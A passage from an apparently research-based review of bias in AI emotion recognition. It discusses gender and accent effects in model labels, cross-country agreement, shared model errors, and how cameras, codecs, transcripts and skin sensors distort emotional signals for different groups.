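*Angry Men, Sad Women*, a 2024 study cited by Herbert and colleagues, did find gender stereotypes when it gave models a situation and a gender and asked for an emotion. The captions describe the scene in more detail, so gender may have less influence, as in the example with a clear description of fear.

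#### Which remedies worked

Herbert and colleagues tried four remedies on Mistral-7B. Three changed only the prompt: an instruction to ignore any gender bias, a pair of examples in which a man and a woman had the same emotions, and a request to explain the reasoning first. The fourth was fine-tuning, or further training, on 100 other captions, each in a male and a female version with identical labels. The last column of the table adds up the χ² values for all 26 emotions, as a rough measure of how strongly the labels depended on gender.

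| Version of Mistral-7B | Labels produced | Emotions with a significant difference | Sum of χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 5,928 | 1 | 23 |
| Instruction to disregard bias | 6,312 | 1 | 19 |
| Matched examples | 10,310 | 5 | 45 |
| Explanation first | 17,199 | 1 | 22 |
| Fine-tuning | 11,450 | 0 | 8 |

The matched examples seem to have made the bias worse, but much of the increase may come from the larger number of labels. This prompt produced 1.7 times as many labels as the original, and χ² grows with the number of labels even when the percentages stay the same. Fine-tuning has the best evidence in its favour, because the χ² sum fell by about two-thirds even though the number of labels nearly doubled. Herbert and colleagues did not compare any of the answers with the annotators' labels, so it is unknown whether the fine-tuned model was also accurate.

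In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on 200 captions about women and another on 200 captions about men, then gave both copies the same 1,000 gender-neutral captions. The copy trained on captions about women predicted suffering 79 times, and the other copy predicted it 20 times. For disquietment, the counts were 76 and 188. The copies may have learned differences in how annotators label men and women, but the gap could also arise because the two random samples of 200 photographs contain different scenes. Training two copies on separate samples of captions about women would show how much of the gap comes from sampling.

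### Matching answers from six countries

Belay and colleagues gave their 400 questions about everyday situations to 11 language models, mostly from 2024. Each prompt named a country, and the researchers compared the model's answer with the majority answer from that country's annotators. The table shows the percentage of matches.

| Country | Best model, English prompt | Best model, local language | GPT-4, English prompt | GPT-4, local language |
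|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 65 | – | 60 | – |
| United Arab Emirates | 61 | 56 | 55 | 48 |
| Germany | 68 | 72 | 51 | 50 |
| Ethiopia | 54 | 51 | 54 | 29 |
| India | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Mexico | 64 | 65 | 64 | 65 |

The models' highest score was 72 per cent, for Germany. The majority answer among German annotators was "neutral" for 87 per cent of the questions, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten every model there. The same program would have scored 58 per cent for the Emirates and about 50 per cent for the United States. Belay and colleagues interpret the differences between countries as signs of which cultures the models represent best, but the scores also depend on how often each country's annotators chose "neutral".

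The effect of language is clearer, because the questions and correct answers stay the same. For Ethiopia, the 11 models averaged 46 per cent with English prompts and 32 per cent with Amharic ones. Some models did no worse in Amharic, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 51 per cent in both languages.

Belay and colleagues recommend naming the country in the prompt, but in their tables this raised accuracy by only about 1 point on average when the prompt was in the local language. Naming the country apparently does little to make up for a model's lack of information about how people there react.

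Many of the mistakes confused one positive emotion with another, or one negative emotion with another. When an answer only had to be positive, negative or neutral, GPT-4's accuracy with Hindi prompts rose from 40 to 62 per cent. These models could therefore be more reliable for a developer who needs only those three categories than for one who needs to separate anger from sadness.

### Expressions that people read differently

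Comparing a model's answer with the majority answer hides how much people disagree. Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept the individual answers in *Chehre*. They filmed 203 people acting out 40 emojis and transferred the movements to synthetic faces. About 30 viewers then rated how well several labels fitted each of the 2,111 videos. Six vision-language models received the same videos and labels.

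In tests from July and August 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the label with the highest average human rating for 43.5 per cent of the videos, GPT-5.6-Terra for 42.7 per cent, and the four open models for 21 to 33 per cent. GPT-5.6-Terra ran with its reasoning switched off and received still frames, so its score may understate its ability.

A person might not score much higher, because the viewers' first choices agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing each viewer's published ratings with the average of the others' would give a human score.

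Azari and colleagues also tested whether a model could reproduce the range of human opinion. For each of the 300 videos on which people disagreed most, they generated 25 sets of ratings per model. A viewer's ratings count as covered if at least one of the model's sets is at least as close to them as the fifth-closest set from another viewer. If a model's ratings varied in the same way as people's, coverage would be about 0.95. GPT-5.6-Terra reached 0.40 when it answered the same prompt 25 times. Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model, reached 0.76, although it chose viewers' most popular label slightly less often than GPT-5.6-Terra. Developers therefore have to test variety and accuracy separately.

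Giving GPT-5.6-Terra 25 different personalities, from very unfriendly to very friendly and from submissive to dominant, raised its coverage to 0.56. Averaging those ratings also helped it identify the viewers' most popular label in 44 per cent of the ambiguous videos, up from 33 per cent. But nobody measured the viewers' personalities, so the experiment doesn't show that friendly people rate faces the way the "friendly" model does. The viewers were also mostly women of about 20 from one university. A more varied group would probably disagree more, giving the models a wider range of opinion to reproduce.

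Models make some similar errors with photographs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave 20 models 11,072 test images from four datasets, including AffectNet and RAF-DB. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched 61.6 per cent of the labels. GPT-4o and GPT-5 matched only about 23 per cent because they usually answered "neutral". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to blurry images, but much smaller models matched over 70 per cent of the labels on the RAF-DB images. Another possible reason is training that discourages guesses about people's feelings. A developer who used GPT-5 as an annotator without checking its answers would get a dataset with most faces labelled "neutral".

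### Accents and evaluation scores

In a University of Washington study from November 2026, models from Google and OpenAI scored interview answers, presentations and English tests spoken in five accents. The models generally ranked Chinese and Nigerian accents lowest, and American and British speakers scored higher even when everyone read the same script (Schlosser, *Accent bias*, 2026).

The study measures evaluation scores, not emotion labels, so it doesn't show that the models detected more anger or less enthusiasm in a Nigerian voice. Lower scores could come from an association between accent and ability, from misheard words, or from differences in pace and fluency that remain when people read the same text.

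Whether the gap is a bias also depends on what the score should measure. An English test can reasonably measure how easily listeners understand a speaker, so some effect of pronunciation may be appropriate. In an interview for a job that involves little speaking, an accent has no bearing on the quality of the answer, so its effect on the score is a bias.

The size of accent effects varies between tasks, so findings from other tasks may not apply to emotion labelling. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much audio models' responses shifted with the speaker's accent. In a check with 24 speakers, its bias score averaged 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The models ranked in roughly the same order of bias as they had with an earlier set of speakers (rank correlation 0.76). Testing models before choosing one can therefore help a developer, provided the test uses the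 intended task.

Replies to different accents can be equally respectful but not equally helpful. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), 88 per cent of comparisons between replies to different accents were ties for respectfulness. But one model, LFM2-Audio, gave its most helpful replies to Southern British voices and its least helpful to Eastern European ones, a gap of 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap between accents was 0.14.

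Researchers could test emotion labels directly by recording the same sentences, with the same intended emotions, in several accents. They could also use Shamsaie and Modarressi's synthetic voices. They could then compare how often a model calls each neutral voice angry or bored, which would show whether it mistakes an accent for an emotion.

### Errors that every copy shares

When one model labels a whole dataset, any bias it has affects the whole dataset, whereas the individual bias of one annotator among a hundred affects only the recordings that person labelled. Running the model again adds little, because its outputs reflect the same learned associations. Averaging the outputs does not remove these associations, just as it does not remove bias shared among annotators.

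The difference also matters for people whom a model scores directly. Suppose five interviewers each have a 20 per cent chance of misreading a nervous applicant as hostile. If their mistakes are independent, all five will misread the applicant about once in 3,000 cases. If five employers use the same model, and it consistently misclassifies this applicant's manner, perhaps because of an unusual smile, all five will get the same wrong result and could reject the applicant.

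Switching to another company's model may not reduce bias if both models learned from similar text. In Smirnov and colleagues' study of social media posts, all nine language models made more errors on men's posts than on women's.

Errors can also pass from one model to the next, as when AffectNet's automatic labels reproduced the annotators' gender bias. In the earlier example with anger and fear, the first model gave anger a probability of 60 per cent for men with ambiguous expressions. If it always outputs the most probable label, the new dataset labels all these men as angry, and a second model trained on it learns to predict anger with near-certainty, as it would from majority votes. Storing the probabilities would keep the figure at 60 per cent but not remove the bias. If the first model also labels the test set, the second will appear accurate because the test labels contain the same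 errors.

A newer approach combines human labels with text from a model. Zhang and colleagues trained a facial expression model, UniFER-7B, partly on 230,000 examples with written reasoning, much of it generated by a language model. They then rewarded it for matching the dataset's labels. It outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on their test. But if annotators mislabelled a man's smile as neutral, this training rewards the model for repeating the mistake. The model may also learn to give a plausible reason for it, so a written explanation is weak evidence that a label is right.

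### The case for machine labels

Models have some advantages over crowds of annotators. A model that takes the most probable label gives nearly the same answer to the same recording every time, and it does not get tired or change its criteria halfway through a dataset. It is also cheap. Belay and colleagues needed at least 12,000 human answers for their 400 questions, at 12 dollars an hour, while a model can produce that many short answers in hours.

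Auditing a model is also easier than auditing human annotators. An annotator who reads the same caption twice, first about a man and then about a woman, is likely to notice, so an experiment on people needs a separate group for each version. A model can process the two versions in separate requests, with no memory of the first. The developer can repeat the test with thousands of pairs, change one word at a time, and check whether a correction worked. If the provider updates the model, the developer has to repeat the audit.

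There is also evidence that models can label emotions in text better than crowd workers. In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, the combined labels of five language models matched the writers' own labels more closely than the combined labels of three people did, mainly because the models missed fewer emotions. Herbert and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which models including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini outperformed people on five tests of emotional intelligence, although people did substantially better on another benchmark.

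The evidence for faces is weaker. A model matched 61.6 per cent of existing labels, but showing that it is better than the people who wrote those labels would require a comparison with self-reports, as in the study of social media posts.

A developer can combine both kinds of annotator by having a model label the whole dataset and people label a random sample from each demographic group, ideally alongside self-reports. With 400 recordings per group, the developer could estimate each group's rate of disagreement between the model and the people to within about 5 percentage points. A much higher rate in one group would show where to collect more human labels, though it would not by itself show whether the model or the people were wrong.

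## Distortion by cameras, microphones and transcripts

People and models can label only what the recording preserves. A dark picture can hide a frown, and a poor phone line can remove the tremor from a voice. In the equation x = a + b·θ + e, blur weakens the visible signs of emotion and so flattens the slope b, while a noisy sensor adds to the random error e. A lamp that casts a shadow over someone's brow for a whole interview can shift the offset a.

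### When noise becomes bias

Noise causes bias when some groups are recorded under worse conditions than others. Suppose a program recognises 80 per cent of angry people in clear recordings and 60 per cent in noisy ones, regardless of their group. If 10 per cent of group A's recordings and 50 per cent of group B's are noisy, the program recognises 78 per cent of angry people in group A and 70 per cent in group B.

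The same distortion can also destroy more of one group's signal than another's. Suppose everyone calls over the same type of phone line, which lowers recognition accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent for group A and from 80 to 65 per cent for group B. The phone line has then created a 10-point gap between the groups.

A developer can distinguish these cases by comparing recordings from the same conditions. In the example with noisy recordings, the gap disappears when the developer compares group A's noisy recordings with group B's, but in the phone example it remains. Better microphones for group B would fix the noisy recordings, but only a different phone line would fix the calls.

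Lin and colleagues report that recordings of people from marginalised groups more often come from echoing rooms or cheap hardware. A model can then use the echo as a clue to who is speaking. If that group also appears mostly with one emotion in the training data, the model can use the echo as a shortcut to identify the emotion, as models did with make-up and smiles. Similarly, in medical research, recordings of patients with a paralysed vocal fold differed from those of healthy people in length and loudness, and models used those differences to detect the illness.

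### Exposure, lighting and skin tone

Many cameras set their exposure for the whole picture, so a face in front of a bright window comes out dark. Dark skin can lose more detail than light skin when this happens. Suppose that, on a camera's brightness scale of 0 to 255, one person's skin measures 160 and another's 40, and that a crease beside the mouth reflects 5 per cent less light than the skin around it. The difference is 8 steps on the lighter face but only 2 on the darker one. If sensor noise also varies by about 2 steps, the crease is clear on the lighter face but hard to see on the darker one. Cameras usually brighten dark tones before saving a picture, which narrows the difference, and setting the exposure for the face would also help.

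Software has to find a face before it can judge the expression. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested this step in products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They applied 15 types of distortion, such as blur, snow and sensor noise, to each of 66,662 photographs, with each type at five strengths. They counted an error whenever the software found a different number of faces in the distorted photograph than in the original.

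One of the four datasets recorded both skin type and lighting. The error rate in that dataset was 9.7 per cent for people with darker skin and 8.5 per cent for people with lighter skin, while it was 12.5 per cent in dim light and 7.8 per cent in bright light. Lighting therefore made about four times as much difference as skin type. If one group filmed itself in dim light 25 percentage points more often than another, lighting alone would create a gap about as large as the one between skin types.

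The software made more errors on everyone in dim light than in bright light. The odds of an error were 9 per cent higher for darker skin than for lighter skin in bright light, but only 3 per cent higher in dim light. Errors also rose with age in all four datasets and were more common for men than for women in three of them.

The test treats whatever the software found in the original photograph as correct, so a face missed both before and after distortion does not count as an error. The figures therefore measure only the errors that distortion adds, and a person's total chance of being missed could be higher.

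In a follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) added three detectors from academic research and measured how well the software located each face after distortion. Distortion reduced all six detectors' performance more for people with darker skin, although the difference disappeared in dim light. In *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022) tested four detectors on photographs from the web. They also found large differences in accuracy by gender and skin tone, but noted that factors other than demographics contributed.

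None of this proves that dark skin itself causes the errors. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) cautions that its authors knew of no research showing conclusively that darker skin is a primary cause of lower accuracy in face recognition, which identifies people rather than emotions. Lighting, exposure and the detector's training data can all differ along with skin tone. Filming the same people at several exposures would help separate these causes.

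Dooley's team argued in 2022 that errors in face detection carry over into emotion recognition, but neither of their studies measured emotion. Their 2021 results for gender and age suggest that distortion can make later steps much less accurate even when the software finds the face. Distortion raised the error rate of Amazon's software for gender from 9.1 to 21.6 per cent, and the average error in its age estimates from 5.9 to 8.3 years.

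The direction of light, as well as its strength, can change how a face looks on camera. An overhead lamp can shade the eyes and make a relaxed brow look lowered, which software may code as AU4, a component of anger. Gunes and Churamani, in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, write that the emotion recognition built into commercial robots works only partially, and only on posed expressions in laboratories where the lighting hardly varies.

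### Head angle, face coverings, resolution and lost frames

When someone turns their head by 40 degrees, horizontal distances in the picture shrink to about 77 per cent, so a smile looks narrower. With a larger turn, one corner of the mouth disappears. Seen from above, the brows appear closer to the eyes, which can look like AU4 (brow lowering). A camera mounted at the height of a standing adult's face films children and wheelchair users from above, so these groups would be recorded under worse conditions even if the software treated everyone filmed from the same angle alike.

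A medical mask hides the lip corners and jaw, so AU12 and AU26 can't be seen. Dark glasses hide the eyelids and often part of the brow. Some face trackers estimate the position of the hidden parts from the visible ones, and if the estimate is close to an average mouth, a smile behind a mask will look neutral. This affects people who cover their faces for religious or medical reasons far more than others.

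In one dataset in the 2021 study by Dooley's team, annotators could not judge the gender of some people who were not children. The error rate for those people was 19.9 per cent, compared with 13.7 per cent for women and 15.4 per cent for men. The researchers suggest that these faces may have been partly covered or small in the picture, but they did not check this.

Low resolution hides small facial movements before large ones. If a slight smile moves a lip corner by 2 per cent of the face's width, the movement spans 4 pixels on a face 200 pixels wide, but only 0.6 of a pixel on a face 30 pixels wide, which is very hard to measure. Software may still find the face, so a high detection rate does not show that the expression can still be read. In the 2022 study, Google's detector handled coarse pixels better than it handled any other distortion on one of the datasets.

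Dropped frames can remove brief expressions from a video. A frown that lasts a fifth of a second fills six frames at 30 frames per second. If a poor connection delivers only two frames per second, the chance that any frame shows the frown is 40 per cent. A long, broad smile will still appear. People with slow connections would therefore seem to have fewer brief expressions. The missing frames also prevent the software from measuring how quickly an expression forms.

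In both studies, Dooley's team distorted single pictures with noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults. The team reported no error rates for turned heads, masks or dropped frames, overall or by group.

### Image compression

Compression saves space by discarding detail that is expensive to store. Most methods judge the result by average pixel error, and a frown changes so few pixels that losing it hardly affects the average. Li, Windsheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Learned Image Compression for Facial Expression Recognition*, added the emotion to what the compressor has to preserve. They trained a neural compressor to minimise

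α × (file size) + β × (pixel error) + γ × (error in the predicted emotion)

where α, β and γ set the importance of each part. Without compression, an existing classifier matched 49.7 per cent of AffectNet's labels across eight emotions. Tuning only the compressor halved the data needed for a given accuracy. Tuning the compressor and the classifier together reduced the data by 89 per cent.

At the strongest setting, the compressor reduced a 256-by-256-pixel picture to roughly 330 bytes. The jointly trained classifier matched 47.5 per cent of the labels on these pictures and 49.3 per cent on the uncompressed ones. At other settings it also reached about 51 per cent on uncompressed pictures, so some of its advantage over the existing classifier comes from the extra training on AffectNet. The researchers did not report accuracy by group, so the loss in accuracy from compression could be larger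 than average for some people.

*Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine neural compression models on faces labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. At very low file sizes, the models made African faces look lighter, and people's ability to identify the original skin type of those faces fell by 32 per cent. Eye shape changed most on Asian faces. Scores on two standard measures of image quality were nearly identical for all the groups, so a developer who relied on them would have missed these changes.

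Training on a racially balanced set of faces reduced the bias with one dataset but not with another. The test with human judges also used extreme compression, about 10 bytes for a 64-by-64-pixel picture, far less than a normal video call uses. A model that redraws someone's eyelids could also remove or create a sign of surprise, though the experiment did not test emotion.

Everyday compression also appears to harm some groups more than others, though again the evidence is not from emotion recognition. Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022), in *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, found that common methods such as JPEG harmed recognition more for certain groups, including people with darker skin, by up to 34.55 per cent. Storing colour at full resolution, which JPEG often does not do, reduced false matches by up to 15.95 per cent. Full-resolution colour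 may help emotion software less, because action units show mainly in shapes and shadows.

### People who disappear with discarded clips

Many developers discard clips in which face-detection software finds no face. Suppose two groups each supply 1,000 clips, and the software finds a face in 95 per cent of group A's and 80 per cent of group B's. Then 950 clips from group A and 800 from group B remain, and group B's share of the dataset falls from 50 to 46 per cent.

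The effect can be much larger when a developer excludes people rather than individual clips. Suppose each person recorded ten clips, and the developer keeps only people with at least eight of them usable. If failures are independent, this rule removes about 1 per cent of the people in group A and 32 per cent of those in group B. In practice, one person's clips often fail together because they were recorded with the same lamp and camera, so the figures would differ.

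Discarding clips also makes the system look better than it is. If the emotion model is right about 75 per cent of the remaining clips in each group, the developer will report equal accuracy. If the discarded clips are counted as failures, accuracy falls to 71 per cent for group A and 60 per cent for group B.

The clips that a filter discards may also show different emotions from those it keeps. People who cry often bow their heads or cover their faces, so the filter may remove clips of the strongest sadness and keep clips of polite smiles. If it does this more often for one group, it creates stereotypical bias, because sadness is then underrepresented in that group's clips. A developer can check for this by recording each discarded clip's group, intended emotion and reason for rejection.

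### Telephone lines and speech codecs

Background noise drowns out the quiet parts of a voice, such as a breathy ending or a slight change in pitch. Echoes blur the boundaries between sounds, which makes pace and pauses harder to measure. Traditional phone lines sample the voice 8,000 times a second, so they cannot carry anything above 4,000 hertz, which includes much of the sound of breath and consonants.

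A codec is a program that compresses speech for transmission and restores it afterwards. In *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio Codecs*, Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025) passed recordings of 630 American speakers through several codecs. They used the program ViSQOL to estimate how much quality each recording lost.

Women's voices lost more quality than men's with every codec. The gap was largest for G.711, which is used in most ordinary phone calls, at 1.24 standard deviations for one of its two versions. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 89 per cent of the men's recordings sounded better with that version than the average woman's. For Opus, which many video-call services use, the gap was 0.80 at 6 kilobits per second and 0.23 at 24. For EnCodec, a neural-network codec, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.37. The researchers found no meaningful differences by age,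 race or dialect.

These are a program's estimates, and human listeners have given less consistent results. The listening tests in *Speech Quality Factors for Traditional and Neural-Based Low Bit Rate Vocoders* (2020) used samples with two speakers each. Samples with two men scored highest with one codec, while those with a woman followed by a man scored highest with Opus.

#### Measuring the loss of emotion

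Sound quality is also a poor guide to how much emotion survives. Meng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AffectCodec*, measured emotion with the emotion degradation rate:

EDR = (F1 on original speech − F1 after the codec) / F1 on original speech × 100%

F1 is the score of a speech emotion classifier. A fall in F1 from 0.64 to 0.53 gives an EDR of 17 per cent, and a lower EDR is better. The table shows the EDR averaged over three classifiers for two datasets of acted emotion, with all emotions counting equally. The abbreviation kbps means kilobits per second.

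| Codec | IEMOCAP, 1.5 kbps | IEMOCAP, 3 kbps | IEMOCAP, 6 kbps | CREMA-D, 1.5 kbps | CREMA-D, 3 kbps | CREMA-D, 6 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 21.2 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.1 | 27.3 | 14.4 |
| DAC | 17.1 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 40.5 | 17.5 | 3.2 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 16.2 | 7.1 | – | 29.4 | 15.7 | – |
| X-Codec | 9.1 | 3.1 | – | 26.7 | 8.5 | – |
| AffectCodec | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 1.2 |

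At 1.5 kbps on CREMA-D, DAC scored higher than SpeechTokenizer on ViSQOL, a measure of audio quality (2.80 compared with 2.41), but lost more of the emotion. The gap between men and women in emotion recognition may therefore be smaller or larger than the large gap in phone quality.

AffectCodec, the researchers' own codec, reserves 3 of the 15 bits in each code for emotion. When they replaced this design with a standard one, the EDR on IEMOCAP at 1.5 kbps rose from 5.3 to 14.4 per cent. AffectCodec was trained on part of IEMOCAP, so its results on CREMA-D, whose speakers were not in the training data, are the fairer test. These bitrates are much lower than the 64 kbps of G.711, so the losses are more relevant to AI models that process speech as compact codes than to ordinary phone calls.

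Tseng and Harwath (2025), in *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs*, added background noise, white noise or echoes to speech before compressing it. At its highest bitrate, DAC held up best of the five codecs they tested, but it still lost some emotional information when the speech had echoes. At 3 kbps, EnCodec preserved more than DAC in most conditions. Developers therefore have to test a codec at the bitrate and in the noise they expect.

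Neither of these studies reports its emotion results by group. An average EDR of 12.7 per cent could mean 5 per cent for half the speakers and about 20 per cent for the others. The comparison would be easy to make because CREMA-D includes its actors' demographic details.

### How noise changes the speaker

People raise their voices in noisy places without meaning to (the Lombard effect). A noisy channel therefore changes the speaker's behaviour as well as the recording. Zhao, Ando and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Does the Lombard Effect Improve Emotional Communication in Noise?* Twelve Japanese voice actors spoke ten sentences in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices, both in quiet and while hearing loud noise through headphones. The microphone did not pick up the noise, so the researchers could measure how the voices changed.

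In noise, the actors spoke louder and at a higher pitch for all four emotions, even sadness. The emotions also became more alike in average pitch and loudness. The words were easier to understand, scoring 0.61 on a standard intelligibility measure, compared with 0.44 for quiet speech with the same noise added.

Thirty-six listeners, three per actor, tried to name each emotion. An error score of 0 meant that they got everything right. Noise raised the score from 0.14 to 0.28 for female speakers and from 0.22 to 0.52 for male speakers. It rose from 0.10 to 0.30 for listeners in their twenties and from 0.42 to 0.64 for those in their fifties. Noise impaired recognition of happy voices most and angry voices least.

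The listeners heard the noise too, so these scores reflect both the change in the speakers' voices and the difficulty of hearing them. Playing the noisy-condition voices to listeners in silence would separate the two effects. With only six speakers of each gender, the difference between men and women is uncertain, though men fared worse here and women fared worse on phone lines.

If a call-centre program has learned from recordings made in quiet rooms that a loud, high voice means anger, it may overestimate the anger of callers who raise their voices over the noise of a busy street or a crowded home. Removing the noise from the recording will not correct this, because the caller's voice is still raised.

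### Errors in transcripts

Many systems also convert speech to text and look for emotion in the words. Transcription mistakes are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In a 2020 test of five commercial systems by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, the average rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers in the United States and 19 per cent for White speakers. Speech recognition has improved much since then, but Lin and colleagues cite work as recent as 2026 in which systems still make more errors with speakers of stigmatised dialects. They also cite a 2025 study of automatically scored job interviews, in which commercial software transcribed second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers.

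Speech disorders cause errors of timing as well as wording. Software may mistake a block in a stutter for silence, or "correct" a repeated word. People with dementia may need to pause in the middle of a sentence, and a program that treats the pause as the end of the sentence cuts them off. Some of these errors are avoidable. In a 2023 study with 91 people who stutter, Colin Lea and colleagues adjusted a consumer system and reduced its word error rate from 25.4 to 9.9 per cent.

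The effect of transcription errors on an emotion score depends on which words are wrong. If "I was not happy" becomes "I was now happy", the word error rate is only 25 per cent, but the emotion is reversed. Losing "um" usually matters much less.

Suppose a sentence's emotion depends on two words, such as "not" and "happy", and transcription errors affect each word independently. At a word error rate of 19 per cent, the chance that at least one of the two is wrong is 34 per cent. At a rate of 35 per cent, it is 58 per cent. These figures are rough because real errors cluster and some involve extra words. Missing emotional words make the transcript more neutral, which flattens the slope, while a misheard word can add an emotion that nobody expressed.

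Koenecke's figures measure transcription accuracy and don't show how much emotion scores change. A developer could measure that change by running the same emotion program on a careful human transcript and an automatic transcript of each recording, then comparing the gap in scores across groups. The human transcripts would need to keep hesitations and dialect grammar, since Lin and colleagues point out that transcription rules can count valid dialect as error.

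### Noise in training, quality checks and several signals

One common remedy is noise augmentation, in which developers add noise, blur or compression to copies of the training recordings and keep the original labels. The experiment by Li, Windsheimer and colleagues suggests that training on distorted pictures can recover much of the lost accuracy. If developers add echoes equally to recordings of all groups and emotions, the model is also less likely to use an echo as a shortcut for predicting emotion.

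Augmentation cannot restore a signal that the channel has destroyed. If the blur removes a frown but the label is still "angry", the model can match the label only by using another feature, such as the shape of the jaw. Too much augmentation could therefore strengthen the link between men and anger. Adding noise to speech recorded in quiet conditions leaves out the Lombard effect, so developers need some recordings of people speaking in real noise.

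Lin and colleagues describe evidence that noise-removal software can introduce faults that harm some speakers' recordings more than others'. Developers should compare accuracy for each group of speakers before and after noise removal.

Quality checks work better during recording than afterwards, because people can redo a poor recording instead of being filtered out of the dataset. A program can measure the brightness and pixel width of the face and the loudness of the voice relative to the room, then prompt the person to move a lamp or try again. In a finished product, the program can withhold a score when the recording is poor. But if it withholds scores far more often for one group, an employer who rejects applicants who have no score will still treat that group worse.

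Using several signals helps most when they fail independently. If the camera and the microphone each fail independently in 20 per cent of calls, both fail in only 4 per cent. If a weak internet connection causes all the failures, both may fail in 20 per cent. A transcript adds little protection against a bad microphone because it comes from the same audio.

Adding sensors also doesn't help if they are in the wrong place. Gunes and Churamani describe a study in which 30 people played a memory game while wearing a heart-rate sensor on the chest and a muscle sensor on the arm they played with. As the game got harder, the players visibly tensed their other hand, which rested on their lap and had no sensor. The researchers tried several machine-learning methods on the recorded signals, but none gave promising results for arousal or valence.

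## Distortion by sensors on the skin and scalp

A pulse sensor works in the dark, and background noise does not affect a sweat sensor. But the skin, sweat and hair beneath a sensor affect what it records, and they differ from person to person. Emotion researchers often use photoplethysmography (PPG), which estimates the pulse from light, electrodermal activity (EDA), which tracks sweating, and electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

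### From green light to a stress estimate

Most smartwatches measure the pulse by shining green light into the wrist and recording how much returns. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels of the skin, the blood absorbs more of the light, and the reflection dips. Software finds these dips and measures the time between them.

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs some of an optical sensor's light as the light enters the skin and again as it leaves. Setchfield, Gorman and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of skin color on optical properties*, pooled published measurements and estimated that dark skin absorbs about 6 to 74 per cent more light than light skin, depending on the wavelength. Only three of the pooled studies measured absorption in the two darkest of the six standard skin types, with 12 people in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

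A pulse estimate can still be accurate when skin absorbs more light. Suppose each heartbeat changes the returning light by 1 per cent and the electronics add noise of about 1 unit. If 1,000 units return from light skin, each beat changes the reading by 10 units. If melanin in darker skin halves the light on the way in and again on the way out, 250 units return and each beat changes the reading by 2.5. The beats still arrive at the same moments, so software can count them, but weaker interference can hide one. The maker can also use brighter light. Garmin has written that its sensors may have to work harder on darker skin, which can use slightly more battery power.

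Programs that infer stress usually look at heart rate and at how much the time between beats varies. Under stress, the heart tends to beat faster and more regularly. One common measure of variability is

RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between successive intervals)

A sensor can measure heart rate well and still be poor at detecting stress. If four successive intervals last 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 20, −30 and 20, and RMSSD is about 24 milliseconds. If the sensor places the beat between the second and third intervals 40 milliseconds too late, the intervals become 800, 860, 750 and 810. RMSSD rises to about 80 milliseconds, while the average heart rate stays at about 75 beats per minute. Because programs tend to treat high variability as a sign of calm, this error could make a tense person look relaxed.

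### The dispute over skin tone

By 2022, at least ten studies had compared the accuracy of wearable heart-rate sensors across skin tones. Four found no difference, four found larger errors on darker skin and two had mixed results.

*Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the most thorough of these tests. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people with each of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), and analysed data from 53 participants. The participants sat still, breathed deeply, walked on a treadmill and typed while wearing one or more of six devices and a patch that recorded the heart's electrical activity, which the researchers treated as correct. The table shows the average size of the error, in beats per minute, for the most and least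 accurate devices of each kind.

| Device | Type | At rest | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch 4 | Consumer | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Xiaomi Miband 3 | Consumer | 10.2 | 13.8 |
| Empatica E4 | Research | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| Biovotion Everion | Research | 16.5 | 19.8 |

Heart-rate errors were on average 30 per cent larger during activity than at rest, and they differed greatly between devices. Skin tone had no significant overall effect in a statistical model (p = 0.63), and errors did not rise steadily as skin got darker. At rest, the average error was largest for skin type 6, at 10.6 beats per minute, and smallest for type 5, at 8.6. During walking, it was largest for type 4 and smallest for type 3.

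However, the effect of skin tone differed significantly between devices, mainly because of the Biovotion. The finding of no effect therefore applies to the average of six devices, and not necessarily to each one.

In a published reply, *Response To*, Colvonen (2021) argued that the study by Bent and colleagues had too few people with the darkest skin (type 6) to support its conclusion. He counted nine, although Bent and colleagues list ten. A rough calculation supports his concern. If people's average errors vary with a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute, a comparison of two groups of ten would miss a real difference of 4 beats per minute more often than not. Arm hair, sweat, temperature and body mass also affect the signal, and a group of ten is too small to show whether dark skin causes errors only in combination with one of them.

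Colvonen also objected to the Fitzpatrick scale, which was designed to classify how easily skin burns in the sun and correlates only weakly with skin colour. Type 6 covers a wide range of tones, so a sensor could fail on the darkest of them without much effect on the group's average. He recommended measuring skin colour with an instrument. Bent and colleagues had taken such a reading on each participant's wrist but based their main comparisons on the Fitzpatrick types.

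#### A test with measured skin colour

Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, measured the skin under each device with a colorimeter. They converted the readings to an angle:

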